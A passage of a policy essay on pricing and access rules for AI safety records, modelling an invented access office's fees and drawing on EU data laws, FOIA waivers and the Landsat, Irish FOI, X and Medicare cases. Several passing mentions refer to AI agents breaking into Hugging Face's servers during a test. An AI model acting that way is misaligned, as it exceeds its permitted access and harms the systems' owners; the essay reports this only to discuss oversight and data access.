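Separate prices can reduce the conflict between covering costs and serving poorer users. Suppose half of the 300 projects the invented office would attract at a zero price are commercial. Firms are less sensitive to price, so their demand is 150 − 0.5*p*, while demand from universities and nonprofits is 150 − 1.5*p*. At a single price of $50,000, the office serves 125 commercial projects and 75 others. If it instead charges universities and nonprofits $20,000 and firms about $73,000, it serves 114 commercial projects and 120 others. Fees still cover all the costs, and the total number of projects served rises from 200 to 234.

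This works only because the firms in the example are willing to pay a high price. If firms and nonprofits each had a demand of 150 − *p*, and nonprofits paid only their marginal cost, the office could raise at most $4.2 million from firms towards its $6 million fixed cost. An office would need evidence of firms' demand before it promised to fund cheap access for nonprofits this way.

It would also have to sort its users, which could be difficult because a professor may consult for an investment fund, and a small company may belong to a large one. Reselling is less of a problem than for most goods, because the records stay in the secure workspace, but a university team could still sell its conclusions.

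### How European law writes the rules

Four European laws contain pricing rules that a drafter could copy. Each uses a different formula, and none currently covers much of an AI developer's records.

When the law obliges a business to share data with another business, Article 9 of the Data Act requires the price to be "non-discriminatory and reasonable" and allows it to "include a margin". The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) allow the holder to count both the cost of making the data available and its investment in collecting or producing the data. Small and medium-sized firms and not-for-profit research organisations pay only for making the data available, and the draft excludes the cost of setting up the sharing system from their bill. In the invented office, they would pay roughly the marginal cost of $20,000.

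The draft counts only the extra costs that a request causes, on top of those of normal business. A holder can't charge for converting its files out of an unusual in-house format if a common one exists. It can charge for anonymisation that a particular request makes necessary, and for access controls set up for one recipient, but not for working out which of its own data are trade secrets.

Such a rule gives the holder a reason to work inefficiently. The invented office can't bill a university for reviewing its whole collection once, but it can add $15,000 to the university's bill if it repeats the review for every project, as in the variant in the previous section. The European Commission warns that holders may stretch the meaning of extra costs by relying on manual or inefficient processes. Its draft asks them to define their costs so that others can compare and audit them. Article 9 also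 requires a holder to explain its calculation in enough detail for the recipient to check it.

The margin would suit safety data poorly. It is meant to encourage investment in data, but developers already keep most incident logs for their own use, and under the draft a holder's own use of the data reduces the margin. The margin may also fall, or disappear, if the recipient's use does not affect the holder's business. To check this, the holder may ask whether the recipient will compete with, replace or interfere with its activities, as a car maker would ask about a rival repair service. An AI developer might say that a critical safety report interferes with its business, and charge the critic more. A law on safety data could prevent this by banning the margin, or by allowing it only where the requester sells a competing product.

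Article 9 now mostly covers data from connected products, such as cars and machines, which Mondaq's *Enforcement Era Of The Data Act Begins* identifies as the Act's main subject. A test log from a developer's own data centre is not such data, though a robot running on the developer's model might generate some. But the article also applies when other EU laws that came into force after 12 September 2025 require data to be shared with businesses, unless those laws have their own rules on payment. If a new EU law required AI developers to open incident logs to insurers but did not set a price, Article 9's rules on payment would probably apply. Article 9 does not cover reports under the AI Act, because that Act came into force in 2024 and its reports go to authorities.

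The 2019 Open Data Directive is more generous to requesters. Under Article 6, in the chapter *Conditions for re-use*, the re-use of public documents "shall be free of charge", although member states may let public bodies recover the marginal cost of supplying documents, anonymising them and protecting confidential business information. According to W3C's *(Revised) PSI Directive Theme*, the first directive, in 2003, let public bodies charge the full cost of collecting and producing data, plus a reasonable return. A revision in 2013 moved towards marginal cost.

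Article 6 has an exception for public bodies that must earn a substantial part of their costs. A legislature that required an access office to cover its costs from fees would therefore release it from the duty to provide documents free. The European Commission's *European legislation on open data* explains that the directive covers only government-held data. It therefore does not apply to records that a developer holds. Copies that a developer had filed with a national authority could come closer to being covered, but most would be confidential.

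The Data Governance Act has a separate fee rule for confidential data that public bodies hold. The rule, as reproduced in Prighter's *Re-use of certain categories of protected data held by public sector bodies*, limits fees to the necessary costs of handling requests and supplying the data. Public bodies may give discounts or free access to small firms, civil society and educational establishments, provided they publish the list of who qualifies. An authority that let researchers read incident reports could use this rule with little change.

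The health data access bodies set up by the European Health Data Space Regulation come closest to the invented office. They stand between the hospitals or companies that hold health data and the researchers who want to use it. The Commission's 2022 proposal let these bodies charge fees "derived from the costs related to conducting the procedure for requests", including the cost of assessing an application and of refusing it (*Articles of the European Health Data Space (EHDS), Article 42, Fees*). The fee could also include an additional amount where neither the access body nor a public body held the data. In the regulation as adopted in 2025, fees come under Article 62. TEHDAS2's *Guideline on fees and penalties* (2026), from a joint project of European health authorities, covers how to set these fees in practice.

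Charging applicants who are refused makes sense for safety data too, because vetting a team costs the same whether or not it gets in. In the invented office, vetting takes 20 hours and costs $3,000. If only successful applicants pay for vetting and the office refuses half of all applicants, each successful team pays $6,000. An application fee would spread the cost more fairly, but a small group with an uncertain chance of approval may not want to risk $3,000.

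The health regulation could cover only a small part of an AI developer's records. SPMS's *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a flyer from Portugal's health ministry services, defines a data holder by its handling of electronic health data in the course of care or other activities in the health sector. A company that runs a diagnostic model for hospitals might qualify. A request might then cover its record of a wrong diagnosis, but would not cover the log of an agent that broke into another company's servers. The rules on research use start to apply on 26 March 2029.

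Some of this may change soon. The proposed Digital Omnibus would move the EU's charging rules for public data into the Data Act, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Digital Omnibus And The Re-use Of Public Data* (2026). The position that member states agreed on 21 October would let public bodies charge very large companies more, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position when The Paypers covered the member states' vote in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

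### When demand falls

Full cost recovery can fail even if the office sets its price correctly at the start. Suppose a large research funder closes its AI programme, and the number of projects that would use the invented office if access were free falls from 300 to 280. At a price of $50,000 per project, the office now serves 180 projects instead of 200. It loses $1 million in fees but saves only $400,000 in marginal costs, which leaves it $600,000 short of covering its costs.

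If the office spreads the fixed cost over 180 projects and charges each one $53,300, the higher price drives away about seven more, and the office still doesn't cover its costs. If it keeps raising the price to close the gap, it ends up charging about $55,500 and serving about 169 projects. A 7 percent fall in demand at a zero price therefore cuts the number of projects by more than 15 percent.

If demand fell slightly further, no price would cover the office's costs. Let *a* be the number of projects that would come at a zero price. Fees above marginal cost bring in (*p* − 20)(*a* − 2*p*) thousand dollars towards the fixed cost. This amount peaks at 2(*a*/4 − 10)², when *p* = *a*/4 + 10. The office needs $6 million to cover the fixed cost, so *a* has to be at least about 259, which is 14 percent below its original level. At that point the office has to charge almost $75,000 and serves only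 about 110 projects. If *a* is any lower, the office loses money at every price.

An office that charges marginal cost does not have this problem. It needs $6 million from elsewhere whether it serves 260 teams or 150, and if *a* fell to 250 it would still serve 210 projects at $20,000 each. However, it depends on whoever provides the $6 million. A fee-funded office depends instead on its customers' budgets, and if many customers rely on grants from the same few funders, their budgets may all shrink in the same year.

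The European Commission suggests that data holders manage uncertain demand by spreading the cost of equipment over its working life, dividing upfront costs by a cautious estimate of the number of users, and adjusting the price every year. If the invented office had planned for 150 projects when demand was still at its original level, it would have charged $60,000 per project. It would then have received 180 projects and ended the year with a $1.2 million surplus, enough to cover the $600,000 shortfall for two years. But it would have turned away 20 projects that could have paid $50,000 each, and the first users would have paid more than their share. The draft warns against charging early users disproportionately more than later ones, so the office would have to return some of the surplus through lower prices, leaving less for a bad year.

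## What fees have done to the use of similar records

The demand figures for the invented office are guesses, because nobody has measured how people who want AI safety data respond to a price. Holders of other records have changed their prices, though. The United States stopped charging for Landsat satellite images in 2008. Ireland began charging for freedom-of-information requests in 2003, and X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. The US Medicare agency announced in 2024 that researchers would have to move to a paid workspace, but it never enforced the change.

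### Satellite images become free

The Landsat satellites have recorded images of the Earth's land since 1972, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps the archive. From 1985 to 2001, when the commercial operator EOSAT ran the programme, an image cost up to $4,400, according to USGS. By 2001 the price was $600, and the agency supplied about 25,000 images that year, which would have brought in about $15 million at that price. USGS made the images free at the end of 2008, and reports that users downloaded more than 1 million in the 2009 fiscal year. *Opening the archive* (2012) puts the 2010 figure at about 2.5 million, a hundred times the 2001 figure.

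The fees mainly shut out work that needed many images. Someone who wanted one picture a year of the same valley for 25 years would have paid $15,000 at the 2001 price. In Satellite Today's *USGS to Make 36 Years of Landsat Data Available on Web* (2008), a speaker named Beck called such comparisons over time the real benefit of the data. An access office that charged for each incident file would discourage similar studies, because a team looking for a pattern across fifty incidents would pay fifty times as much as a team reading about one.

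But more than the price changed in 2008. Customers had previously chosen from two to four kinds of processing, while the free images came in one standard form, corrected for terrain. An archived USGS page lists download as the only means of delivery. USGS recalls that it had spent a few years preparing the archive and building tools to handle so much data, and *Opening the archive* also credits better methods for analysing large collections. We therefore can't tell from Landsat how much of the increase came from the price and how much from easier technical access. Download counts also overstate the growth in use, since people take free images they may never open.

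An older comparison gives a better idea of the effect of price. According to USGS's *Landsat Downloads Top 100 Million* (2020), the agency's best year for sales was 1976, when it sold about 250,000 images, on film and in digital form, at $20 each. By 2001 the price was thirty times as high, or roughly ten times after inflation, and sales were a tenth as large. Computers had made the images much easier to use by then, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the images had changed, and buyers in 2001 could choose from other satellites.

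Only part of this carries over to safety data. A satellite image can go to a million people without further review, but each project in the invented office takes 90 hours of staff time. If free access raised its 200 projects a hundredfold, the office would need about 1,100 people to serve them. A redacted collection of incident reports is more like a satellite image, because the office clears it once for everybody. The Landsat approach of one standard format and a free download makes sense for such a collection, and the number of readers hardly affects the cost.

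### A €15 fee in Ireland

Ireland's Freedom of Information Act of 1997 lets people request records from public bodies. In July 2003 the government introduced charges of €15 for a request, €75 for an internal review of a refusal and €150 for an appeal to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Act (Office of the Information Commissioner, *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003*, 2004). Going through all three stages cost €240. People asking only for their own personal records paid nothing.

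Public bodies received 18,443 freedom of information requests in 2003, according to The Irish Times' *Sharp fall in FoI requests since fees introduced*. The newspaper's *Freedom of Information requests fall 50% in 2004* reported that requests fell by 32 percent in 2004, to about 12,500, and appeals to the Commissioner fell by 61 percent. The headline's 50 percent refers to "total usage" and is hard to reconcile with the 32 percent.

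The fall may look larger than it was, because some people probably hurried to apply before the fees began in July 2003. Requests that year were 7 percent above 2002, even though the fees applied for half the year. Compared with 2002, the drop is about 27 percent. But these totals include personal requests, which stayed free, so requests that carried a fee probably fell by more. The effect also lasted. Irish Examiner's *Freedom of Information requests decline 36%* later reported annual requests more than a third below their 2003 level, although the Act by then covered many more bodies.

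The response was surprisingly large for such a small fee. In a parliamentary debate recorded by the Oireachtas (2004), a defender of the charges complained that journalists' employers apparently could not afford €15 but expected taxpayers to pay most of a €125 cost. If that cost is right, the fee covered about an eighth of it. If the invented office charged an eighth of its marginal cost, or $2,500, it would lose only five of 300 projects under its demand formula. Ireland's experience suggests that the first small charge can drive away many more people than a straight demand line predicts. I expect a milder effect on research teams, since $2,500 is a minor expense in a year's project, but a reporter or a citizen with a single question may behave much as the Irish did.

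Small fees may not raise much money either. The Irish Examiner's *O’Reilly calls for cut in FOI fees as requests drop by 50%* reported that the Commissioner told a parliamentary committee the fees did not cover the €15,000 spent on collecting them. She may have meant only the appeal fees her own office collected, because a thousand ordinary requests would have brought in that amount.

Of the four cases, Ireland gives the clearest evidence about price. People made requests in much the same way before and after July 2003, so a change in technical access cannot explain the fall. But the law had also changed. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a wider definition of "Government" let officials withhold more documents, and some people may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal. The speaker in the 2004 debate replied that nobody had used several of the new powers in 2003.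 That makes the fees the more likely cause, but it does not rule out the expectation of refusal, since new powers can discourage requests even if nobody has used them.

The fall in appeals matters most for safety data. Appeals fell faster than requests, so there were about 43 percent fewer appeals per request. An access office will face difficult decisions about trade secrets and dangerous detail, and an appeal may be the only way to find out that it has redacted too much. In a small field, one successful appeal can also open the same kind of record to everyone else. None of the seven jurisdictions the Commissioner studied charged for internal review, and only Ontario charged for an appeal to the commissioner, at less than half the Irish rate.

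Ireland eventually reversed most of this. Under the 2014 Act, a request is free, an internal review costs €30 and an appeal costs €50, according to dentalhealth.ie's *Fees for Information Requests and Reviews*. Public bodies may still charge for finding and copying records when that costs more than €100, which can happen with unusually broad requests.

### X charges for its data, then screens researchers

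Academics used to collect Twitter posts in bulk through a free programming interface, or API. They wrote thousands of papers with the data (*What happened to academic research on Twitter*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2023). In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access.

The new packages for large users cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month, or up to $2.5 million a year. In a letter carried by Nieman Lab, researchers compared this with the Decahose, an earlier low-cost service that supplied a tenth of all tweets, about a billion a month. The most expensive new package offered a fifth as many tweets for about 400 times the price, so each tweet cost roughly 2,000 times as much.

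The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed academics and other public-interest researchers twice. In the first survey, respondents listed more than 250 projects that would be in danger without free or cheap access, including studies of harmful content, emergencies and how people read the news. The 167 respondents to a later survey reported more than 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. The first figure is a forecast, collected while the coalition was campaigning against the charges. People whose work had suffered also had more reason to answer the second survey. The surveys are good evidence that research stopped, but not of what share of it stopped.

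Researchers worried about lawsuits as well as price. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a critic of its moderation, and accused it of improperly accessing data. Dang reported that 104 of the 167 respondents were concerned about possible legal action over their use of data or their findings. X's interface had not become easier or harder to operate, so we can learn something from this example about the effect of price when technical access stays the same. But the smaller data allowance and the fear of a lawsuit also discouraged researchers.

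European law then removed the fee but did not restore access. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, entitles qualified researchers to large platforms' public data if they study systemic risks in the European Union. (Vetted researchers can request non-public data under another part of the article.) According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), researchers' only effective option until 9 November 2023 was to buy access, which did not meet the law's requirements. X argued that charging a fee did not prove a breach. The Commission found a breach and fined X €120 million for this and two unrelated failings.

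X opened an application form that November and received 143 applications by the end of the year. It approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had rejected 243 applications, 95.3 percent of those it had decided, which implies about a dozen approvals. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the public knows this because a committee of the US House of Representatives published the confidential decision with inconsistent redactions. The number of rejections is blacked out in one paragraph but legible in a footnote.

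X based about half of its rejections on the claim that the research was not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission examined four of these rejections closely and concluded that X had misread the law. X also turned away researchers because their universities were outside the EU, and it asked applicants for details of board members and indirect funders that the law did not require. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had written a narrow proposal so that it would be "impossible for X to reject". Counting approvals misses this loss, because the researcher gets access but studies less than they had planned.

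Only three employees reviewed the applications, alongside their other work. The invented office allows 20 hours to vet a team. At that rate, 255 decisions would take 5,100 hours, the work of about six full-time staff for the six months between November and May. Checking someone who wants public posts should take less time than checking someone who wants an agent's transcripts, but three part-time reviewers would still have struggled. Because a developer that charges nothing can still limit access through delay, any legal right to free safety data needs a budget for reviewers and a deadline for decisions.

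Like an AI developer, X also has a stake in what researchers find. But researchers who lost access to X could move to another platform, and some did, while researchers cannot learn what went wrong at one AI developer from another's incident logs.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free data, screen their applications faster and stop contractually banning them from scraping its pages (collecting public posts automatically). According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission then clarified several points and gave X until January 2027. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*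 warns that admitting researchers is not enough, since its authors' comparison of research interfaces with what users see suggests that the interfaces can give an incomplete picture. Researchers using a safety-data scheme would likewise have to ask which transcripts the developer had put in the collection.

### A paid workspace for Medicare data

Researchers who study American health care rely on the records of Medicare, which mainly insures older people, and Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, or CMS, sells copies of these records to approved institutions, which keep them on their own secure computers. It also runs a secure online workspace. In February 2024 the agency announced that it would stop sending out copies for outside research and that most researchers would have to use the workspace from August. It cited data security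 and the growing cost of supplying copies.

Three researchers at the Brookings Institution (2024) compared the charges in a letter to the agency.

| Medicare and Medicaid data: charge | Copies held by the institution | CMS workspace |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the full data | About $200,000 | No separate charge |
| New project with one user, first year | $2,000 | At least $35,000 |
| Same project, each later year | Nothing | $23,000 |
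| Each extra user, first year | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Each extra user, each later year | Nothing | $13,000 |

At these rates, three people working on one project for three years would pay at least $173,000 in the workspace, compared with $2,000 at a university that already held the data. An institution without a copy that needed one year of data for a few short, single-user projects would save money in the workspace until about its seventh project. The Brookings researchers used the workspace for this reason, but they thought that large institutions with existing copies probably produced much of the research.

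They expected graduate students and junior academics without grants to drop out first, along with exploratory projects and quick studies of current policy. They also pointed out that journals can take years to review a paper, and that researchers may need the data again each time a referee asks for a change. KFF (2024), a health policy organisation, told CMS that it would probably have to employ fewer analysts, do less research or find new funding. According to APTA (2024), the physical therapists' association, more than 375 researchers signed a letter of protest.

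Fees were only part of the complaint. Carey, Nicholas and Roberts, who organised a separate letter from health economists, objected that the workspace had too little storage and computing power for some of their methods. The workspace also restricted uploads, so researchers could not combine the records with other large, sensitive datasets. A well-funded team might have paid the fees and still been unable to do its work. The plan would have raised prices and made technical access harder at the same time, so even a measured fall in research would not have shown which change caused it.

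No such fall occurred, because CMS postponed the move in April 2024, first until at least 2025 and then until at least 2026. The agency asked for comments again in January 2025 and received nearly 400 responses, according to AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers that had campaigned against the plan. In 2026 it delayed the requirement indefinitely. The figures for lost research in this case are therefore all predictions, mostly from people who would have had to pay.

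CMS found another way to address some of its security concerns. *Updated Security Requirements* (2026), from ResDAC, the centre that handles researchers' applications, lists the rules that took effect on 11 August. Institutions must meet newer security standards and, within 90 days of shipment, destroy the disks or drives on which the data arrive. Researchers who want to extend their access must report what they have published each year. AcademyHealth adds that CMS promised at least twelve months' notice of any price change, which would let a team include the new charge in its next grant application.

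An access office for AI safety data could not copy that solution for its most sensitive records. Universities already had Medicare files on approved computers, but a developer is unlikely to send transcripts containing working attacks to dozens of campuses. A secure workspace is probably the only option for such records, so how the office charges for it matters more.

A fee for each user is a particularly poor choice because it encourages a team to give one person access and have everyone else trust that person's reports. At Medicare's rates, the second and third evaluators to read OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in would have added $40,000 to the first year's bill. Safety research needs people to check one another's reading of the evidence, and adding a reader from a team that has already been vetted costs the office little more than another background check and login.

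The Brookings researchers instead proposed a "site license", under which an institution would pay a lump sum each year, perhaps about $200,000, and then only the marginal cost of each project. In the invented office, thirty such licences would cover the $6 million fixed cost, and each project could pay $20,000. But AI safety research may not have thirty institutions with that much to spend, and a small group outside them would still need another way to get access. The researchers preferred that large research funders pay the lump sum, so that scholars at poorer institutions could benefit too.

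## Free access in the public interest

A research group that can't pay $20,000 for a project and has no site licence can read safety data only if somebody else covers the cost. Public-interest access means free or reduced-price access for work that mainly benefits people other than the requester. An office that offers it can decide who qualifies by type of requester, admitting universities, charities and newspapers, or by the purpose of the work, whoever does it.

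Granting free access based on who applicants are is easy, because a clerk can check a university's registration in minutes and applicants know in advance whether they qualify. But a professor who consults for an investment fund would get in free, while a company's engineer writing a report that everybody will use would have to pay. Judging applicants by their purpose handles both cases better, but someone has to read every proposal, and applicants will describe their purpose in whatever way helps them qualify.

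### American fee categories and the waiver

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, uses both methods. According to the Department of Justice's *New Fee Waiver Policy Guidance*, the Act has had three fee levels since April 1987, which depend on who the requester is and how they will use the records. In the statutory text that Access Reports reproduces, commercial requesters pay for searching, copying and review. Educational and noncommercial scientific institutions and the news media pay only for copying, and everyone else pays for searching and copying.

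The invented office could copy these levels. Its marginal cost of $20,000 per project includes $6,500 for the workspace, the nearest equivalent to copying, and $4,500 for extracting records, the nearest equivalent to searching. University teams and journalists would pay $6,500 for the workspace alone, firms would pay the full $20,000, and everyone else would pay $11,000 for the workspace and extraction. Nobody would pay more than the marginal cost, so the fees would not contribute to the fixed cost.

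Requesters in any category can also ask for a fee waiver. They qualify if disclosure is likely to add significantly to public understanding of what the government does and is not mainly in their own commercial interest. An access office would have to replace "what the government does" with something like "the risks of AI systems". FOIA Wiki's *Fee Waivers* explains that lack of money alone does not qualify a requester, and the same rule would suit safety data. A doctoral student without a grant would get free access because her findings would help other people, but a struggling security firm that wanted the same files to win a client would not.

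Many requests serve both the public and the requester. An archived copy of the Department of Labor's rules tells officials to compare the two interests and grant a fee waiver if the public interest is greater. If a news organisation has met the public-interest standard, officials ordinarily presume that its request mainly serves the public. But according to *Guidelines for Waiver of Fees*, from the US Navy command NAVSEA, giving journalists an automatic waiver would go against the law, because Congress had already given the news media their own fee category in 1986.

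Identity can also be hard to judge. After appeals court rulings in 2015 and 2016, the Department of Justice revised its rules on who counts as news media or as an educational institution.

Freedom of Information Act fees typically go into the general revenues of the United States, not to the agency that charges them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Information Act Fees for Government Information*. An official therefore gains nothing for the agency by refusing a waiver. But the agency also gets no extra money when requests increase, so it can't use fees to hire staff and shorten the queue. An access office funded by its fees could hire staff as paid requests increased, but it would have a financial reason to refuse waivers.

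### Europe's vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for access to the internal data of very large platforms and search engines, as distinct from the public posts that X was fined for withholding. A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's base country decides and, if it approves, sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and conditions of access.

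*Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for vetted researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need the specific data requested for the period requested. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge. Vetted researchers must therefore qualify by both identity and purpose, whereas a FOIA requester can get a lower fee by qualifying on either.

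The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, neither allows nor forbids platforms to charge researchers. Its only rule on who pays is that a platform that disputes the regulator's decision and requests mediation must bear the full cost of the mediation. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, and must then obtain documents showing that the operator provides computing power that is "appropriate and sufficient" for the project, but the regulation doesn't specify who pays the operator. Computing for a study of posts on a social network might cost a few thousand dollars. For a study of agents' transcripts it could cost $400,000, the value of the credits METR and Redwood used, so a law on safety data that borrowed this procedure would need to specify who pays for computing.

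Platforms have 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, on the grounds that they don't have the data or that access would seriously endanger their security or confidential information. The European Commission says commercial considerations should lead to different conditions of access rather than an automatic refusal. Under similar rules, an AI developer worried about trade secrets could ask that researchers view the data only in a secure room, but could not refuse access for that reason alone.

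Applying for free access can still take a lot of work. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a third colleague, all at Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected them on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. These included proving that they were university researchers, which they failed because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which is easier for a well-staffed university than for a three-person nonprofit.

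The regulator also has to handle a large number of applications. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that the regulator surveyed prospective applicants before the scheme opened, and 103 of them expected to file a total of 602 applications in the first year. At the 20 hours per vetting assumed for the invented office, that would keep about seven people busy full-time. The Irish law firm Matheson reported that by around the middle of 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet sent any requests to platforms. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms in May to prepare the first requests.

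Researchers may soon be able to use this procedure to get some of OpenAI's records. Koenig (2026), in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, reported on 31 August that the Commission had placed ChatGPT under the Act's stricter rules. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers could plausibly ask how ChatGPT answers people who talk about suicide, and what OpenAI found when it tested those answers internally. They would struggle to get the logs of the July break-in at Hugging Face, because an internal cybersecurity test is not part of the service that the Commission designated.

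### Free models, but not free records

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes an explicit promise of free access. Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the Code will give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety restrictions. They do not have to do this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The glossary defines neither "adequate" nor "free", so a developer could argue that a modest allowance of credits is enough.

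Measure 3.5 covers models but not incident records. An evaluator could test the model that caused an incident but would have no right to read the log. Testing is a poor substitute, because a model may behave differently the next time. The measure also applies only to models on the market, so evaluators could not use it to examine unreleased ones.

Other parts of the Code cover material closer to safety records. Evaluators who test a model before release should receive, as appropriate, past evaluation results, information about training data, and a computing budget, though the appendix that provides for this doesn't use the word "free". Reports on serious incidents, including any related pattern of near misses, go to the European AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. Developers must keep the documents for at least five years, but outside evaluators have no right to see them. The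 public gets summaries of a developer's safety framework and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### Four difficult requesters

The following table applies these rules to four requesters who might want the same incident logs. The Code's column covers access to models because the Code grants no access to logs.

| Requester | FOIA | Article 40, internal data | Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | A test of purpose |
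|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Pays for copying; may get a waiver | Eligible | Eligible if it meets the developer's criteria | Free if it publishes |
| Journalist | Pays for copying; may get a waiver | Not eligible without a research organisation | Eligible only if qualified as an evaluator | Free if the story informs the public |
| Insurer | Pays for searching, copying and review | Not eligible | Unlikely to meet the criteria | Pays, except for work it publishes |
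| Nonprofit evaluator with money from a rival's investors | Depends on whom it is acting for | Doubtful | Eligible: only ties to the developer under test count | Free, with conditions |

A university team's request can still serve a commercial interest, because an insurer could pay the team to do the analysis that the insurer would otherwise have done itself. Under the FOIA definition that the Department of Justice quotes, a use is commercial if it furthers the profit interests of either the requester or the person on whose behalf the request is made. An access office should likewise ask on whose behalf the team is requesting the data, and require the team to publish whatever it tells its sponsor.

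Journalists fare best in America and worst in Europe. Coimisiún na Meán tells journalists that they may apply, but only people affiliated with a research organisation can become vetted researchers. People without an affiliation can still seek public data if they meet the other conditions. Some civil society groups that do scientific research may count as research organisations, but a newspaper would struggle to qualify. The affiliation requirement makes some sense for raw transcripts, which need secure handling and weeks of analysis, but less for a redacted incident report, which a reporter could read in an afternoon and explain to a wide audience.

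An insurer that wants logs to set its own premiums should pay for them. But it might offer to publish a table of how often each kind of incident happens and how much it costs, which would benefit other insurers, regulators and customers. The Department of Labor's comparison of interests would allow a waiver if that public benefit were larger than the insurer's own interest. The office could charge the insurer first and refund the fee once the insurer published the table.

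The evaluator is the hardest case. Its investors may gain if it finds something damaging, but the finding may also be true and important. The Code requires only that the evaluator be independent of the developer it examines, so it can take money from a rival. Under Article 40, an applicant must show that it is independent of commercial interests, not just disclose them. The delegated regulation narrows this to interests relevant to the specific project, so an evaluator whose donors have no say in what it studies might still qualify.

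If an office refused every evaluator whose donors hold shares in an AI company, it could be left with few competent applicants, and developers would have an easy way to exclude critics. The office could instead give such an evaluator free access if its donors can neither choose the topic nor see results before the public does. It should still withhold anything that would help a competitor build a better model, such as training methods. If the donors commissioned the work, they should pay for the access.

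A workable test for free access would start with purpose. The work must address a risk to other people, and applicants must publish their findings without giving anyone early access to them. Staff could save time by taking universities at their word on most points and checking one in ten of their applications, while reading every application from a firm.

### When the developer chooses whom to admit

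At present, free access mostly means credits for using a developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give credits to approved outside researchers. Credits help with experiments and can pay for analysing long transcripts, but they don't give researchers access to any logs.

Developer-run access can be fast. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in 37 days after OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. By comparison, Article 40 gives a regulator 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, just to decide whether an applicant can begin.

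The disadvantage is that the developer learns what outsiders plan to look for and can reject proposals it finds awkward. Suppose 40 teams apply for 20 places, and ten of the teams want to study a failure the developer would rather not discuss. The developer can fill all 20 places from the other 30 teams. The resulting papers may all be honest, but none will cover the failure, and readers won't be able to tell that anyone asked to study it. Teams that hope to return also have reason to avoid difficult questions and soften their findings.

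A company can also end a voluntary programme. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year after Twitter ended free access for academics. A university can't easily plan a four-year doctorate around data that a company may withdraw partway through.

As X's rejections showed, a legal duty doesn't solve the problem if the company still handles the applications. In the first year of access to public data under Article 40, researchers met inconsistent forms, delays and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. The Code of Practice is meant to limit a developer's discretion. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They also can't normally delay publication for more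 than 30 business days after learning of the findings. These protections are useful to applicants who are accepted, but Measure 3.5 provides no appeal for those who are rejected, and the developer judges applications against criteria it wrote itself.

Developers could keep providing the credits and the records while an outside panel chose the teams. The panel would publish how many applications it received, how many it rejected and why. A developer could object on security grounds, as platforms can under Article 40, but would have to persuade the panel. This would be slower than developers inviting teams themselves, so the panel would need a quicker procedure for urgent incidents, perhaps with a short list of teams it had already vetted.

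### What a free tier costs the invented office

Suppose the invented office has the same costs and total demand as before, but two-thirds of the projects it would receive if access were free are in the public interest. If *p* is the price in thousands of dollars, demand is 200 − 1.5*p* for public-interest projects and 100 − 0.5*p* for commercial ones.

| Invented office: prices | Public-interest projects | Commercial projects | Fees collected | Total cost | Needed from elsewhere |
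|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $50,000 | 125 | 75 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | Nothing |
| Public-interest free, commercial $50,000 | 200 | 75 | $3.75 million | $11.5 million | $7.75 million |
| Public-interest free, commercial $100,000 | 200 | 50 | $5.0 million | $11.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Public-interest free, commercial $110,000 | 200 | 45 | $4.95 million | $10.9 million | $5.95 million |

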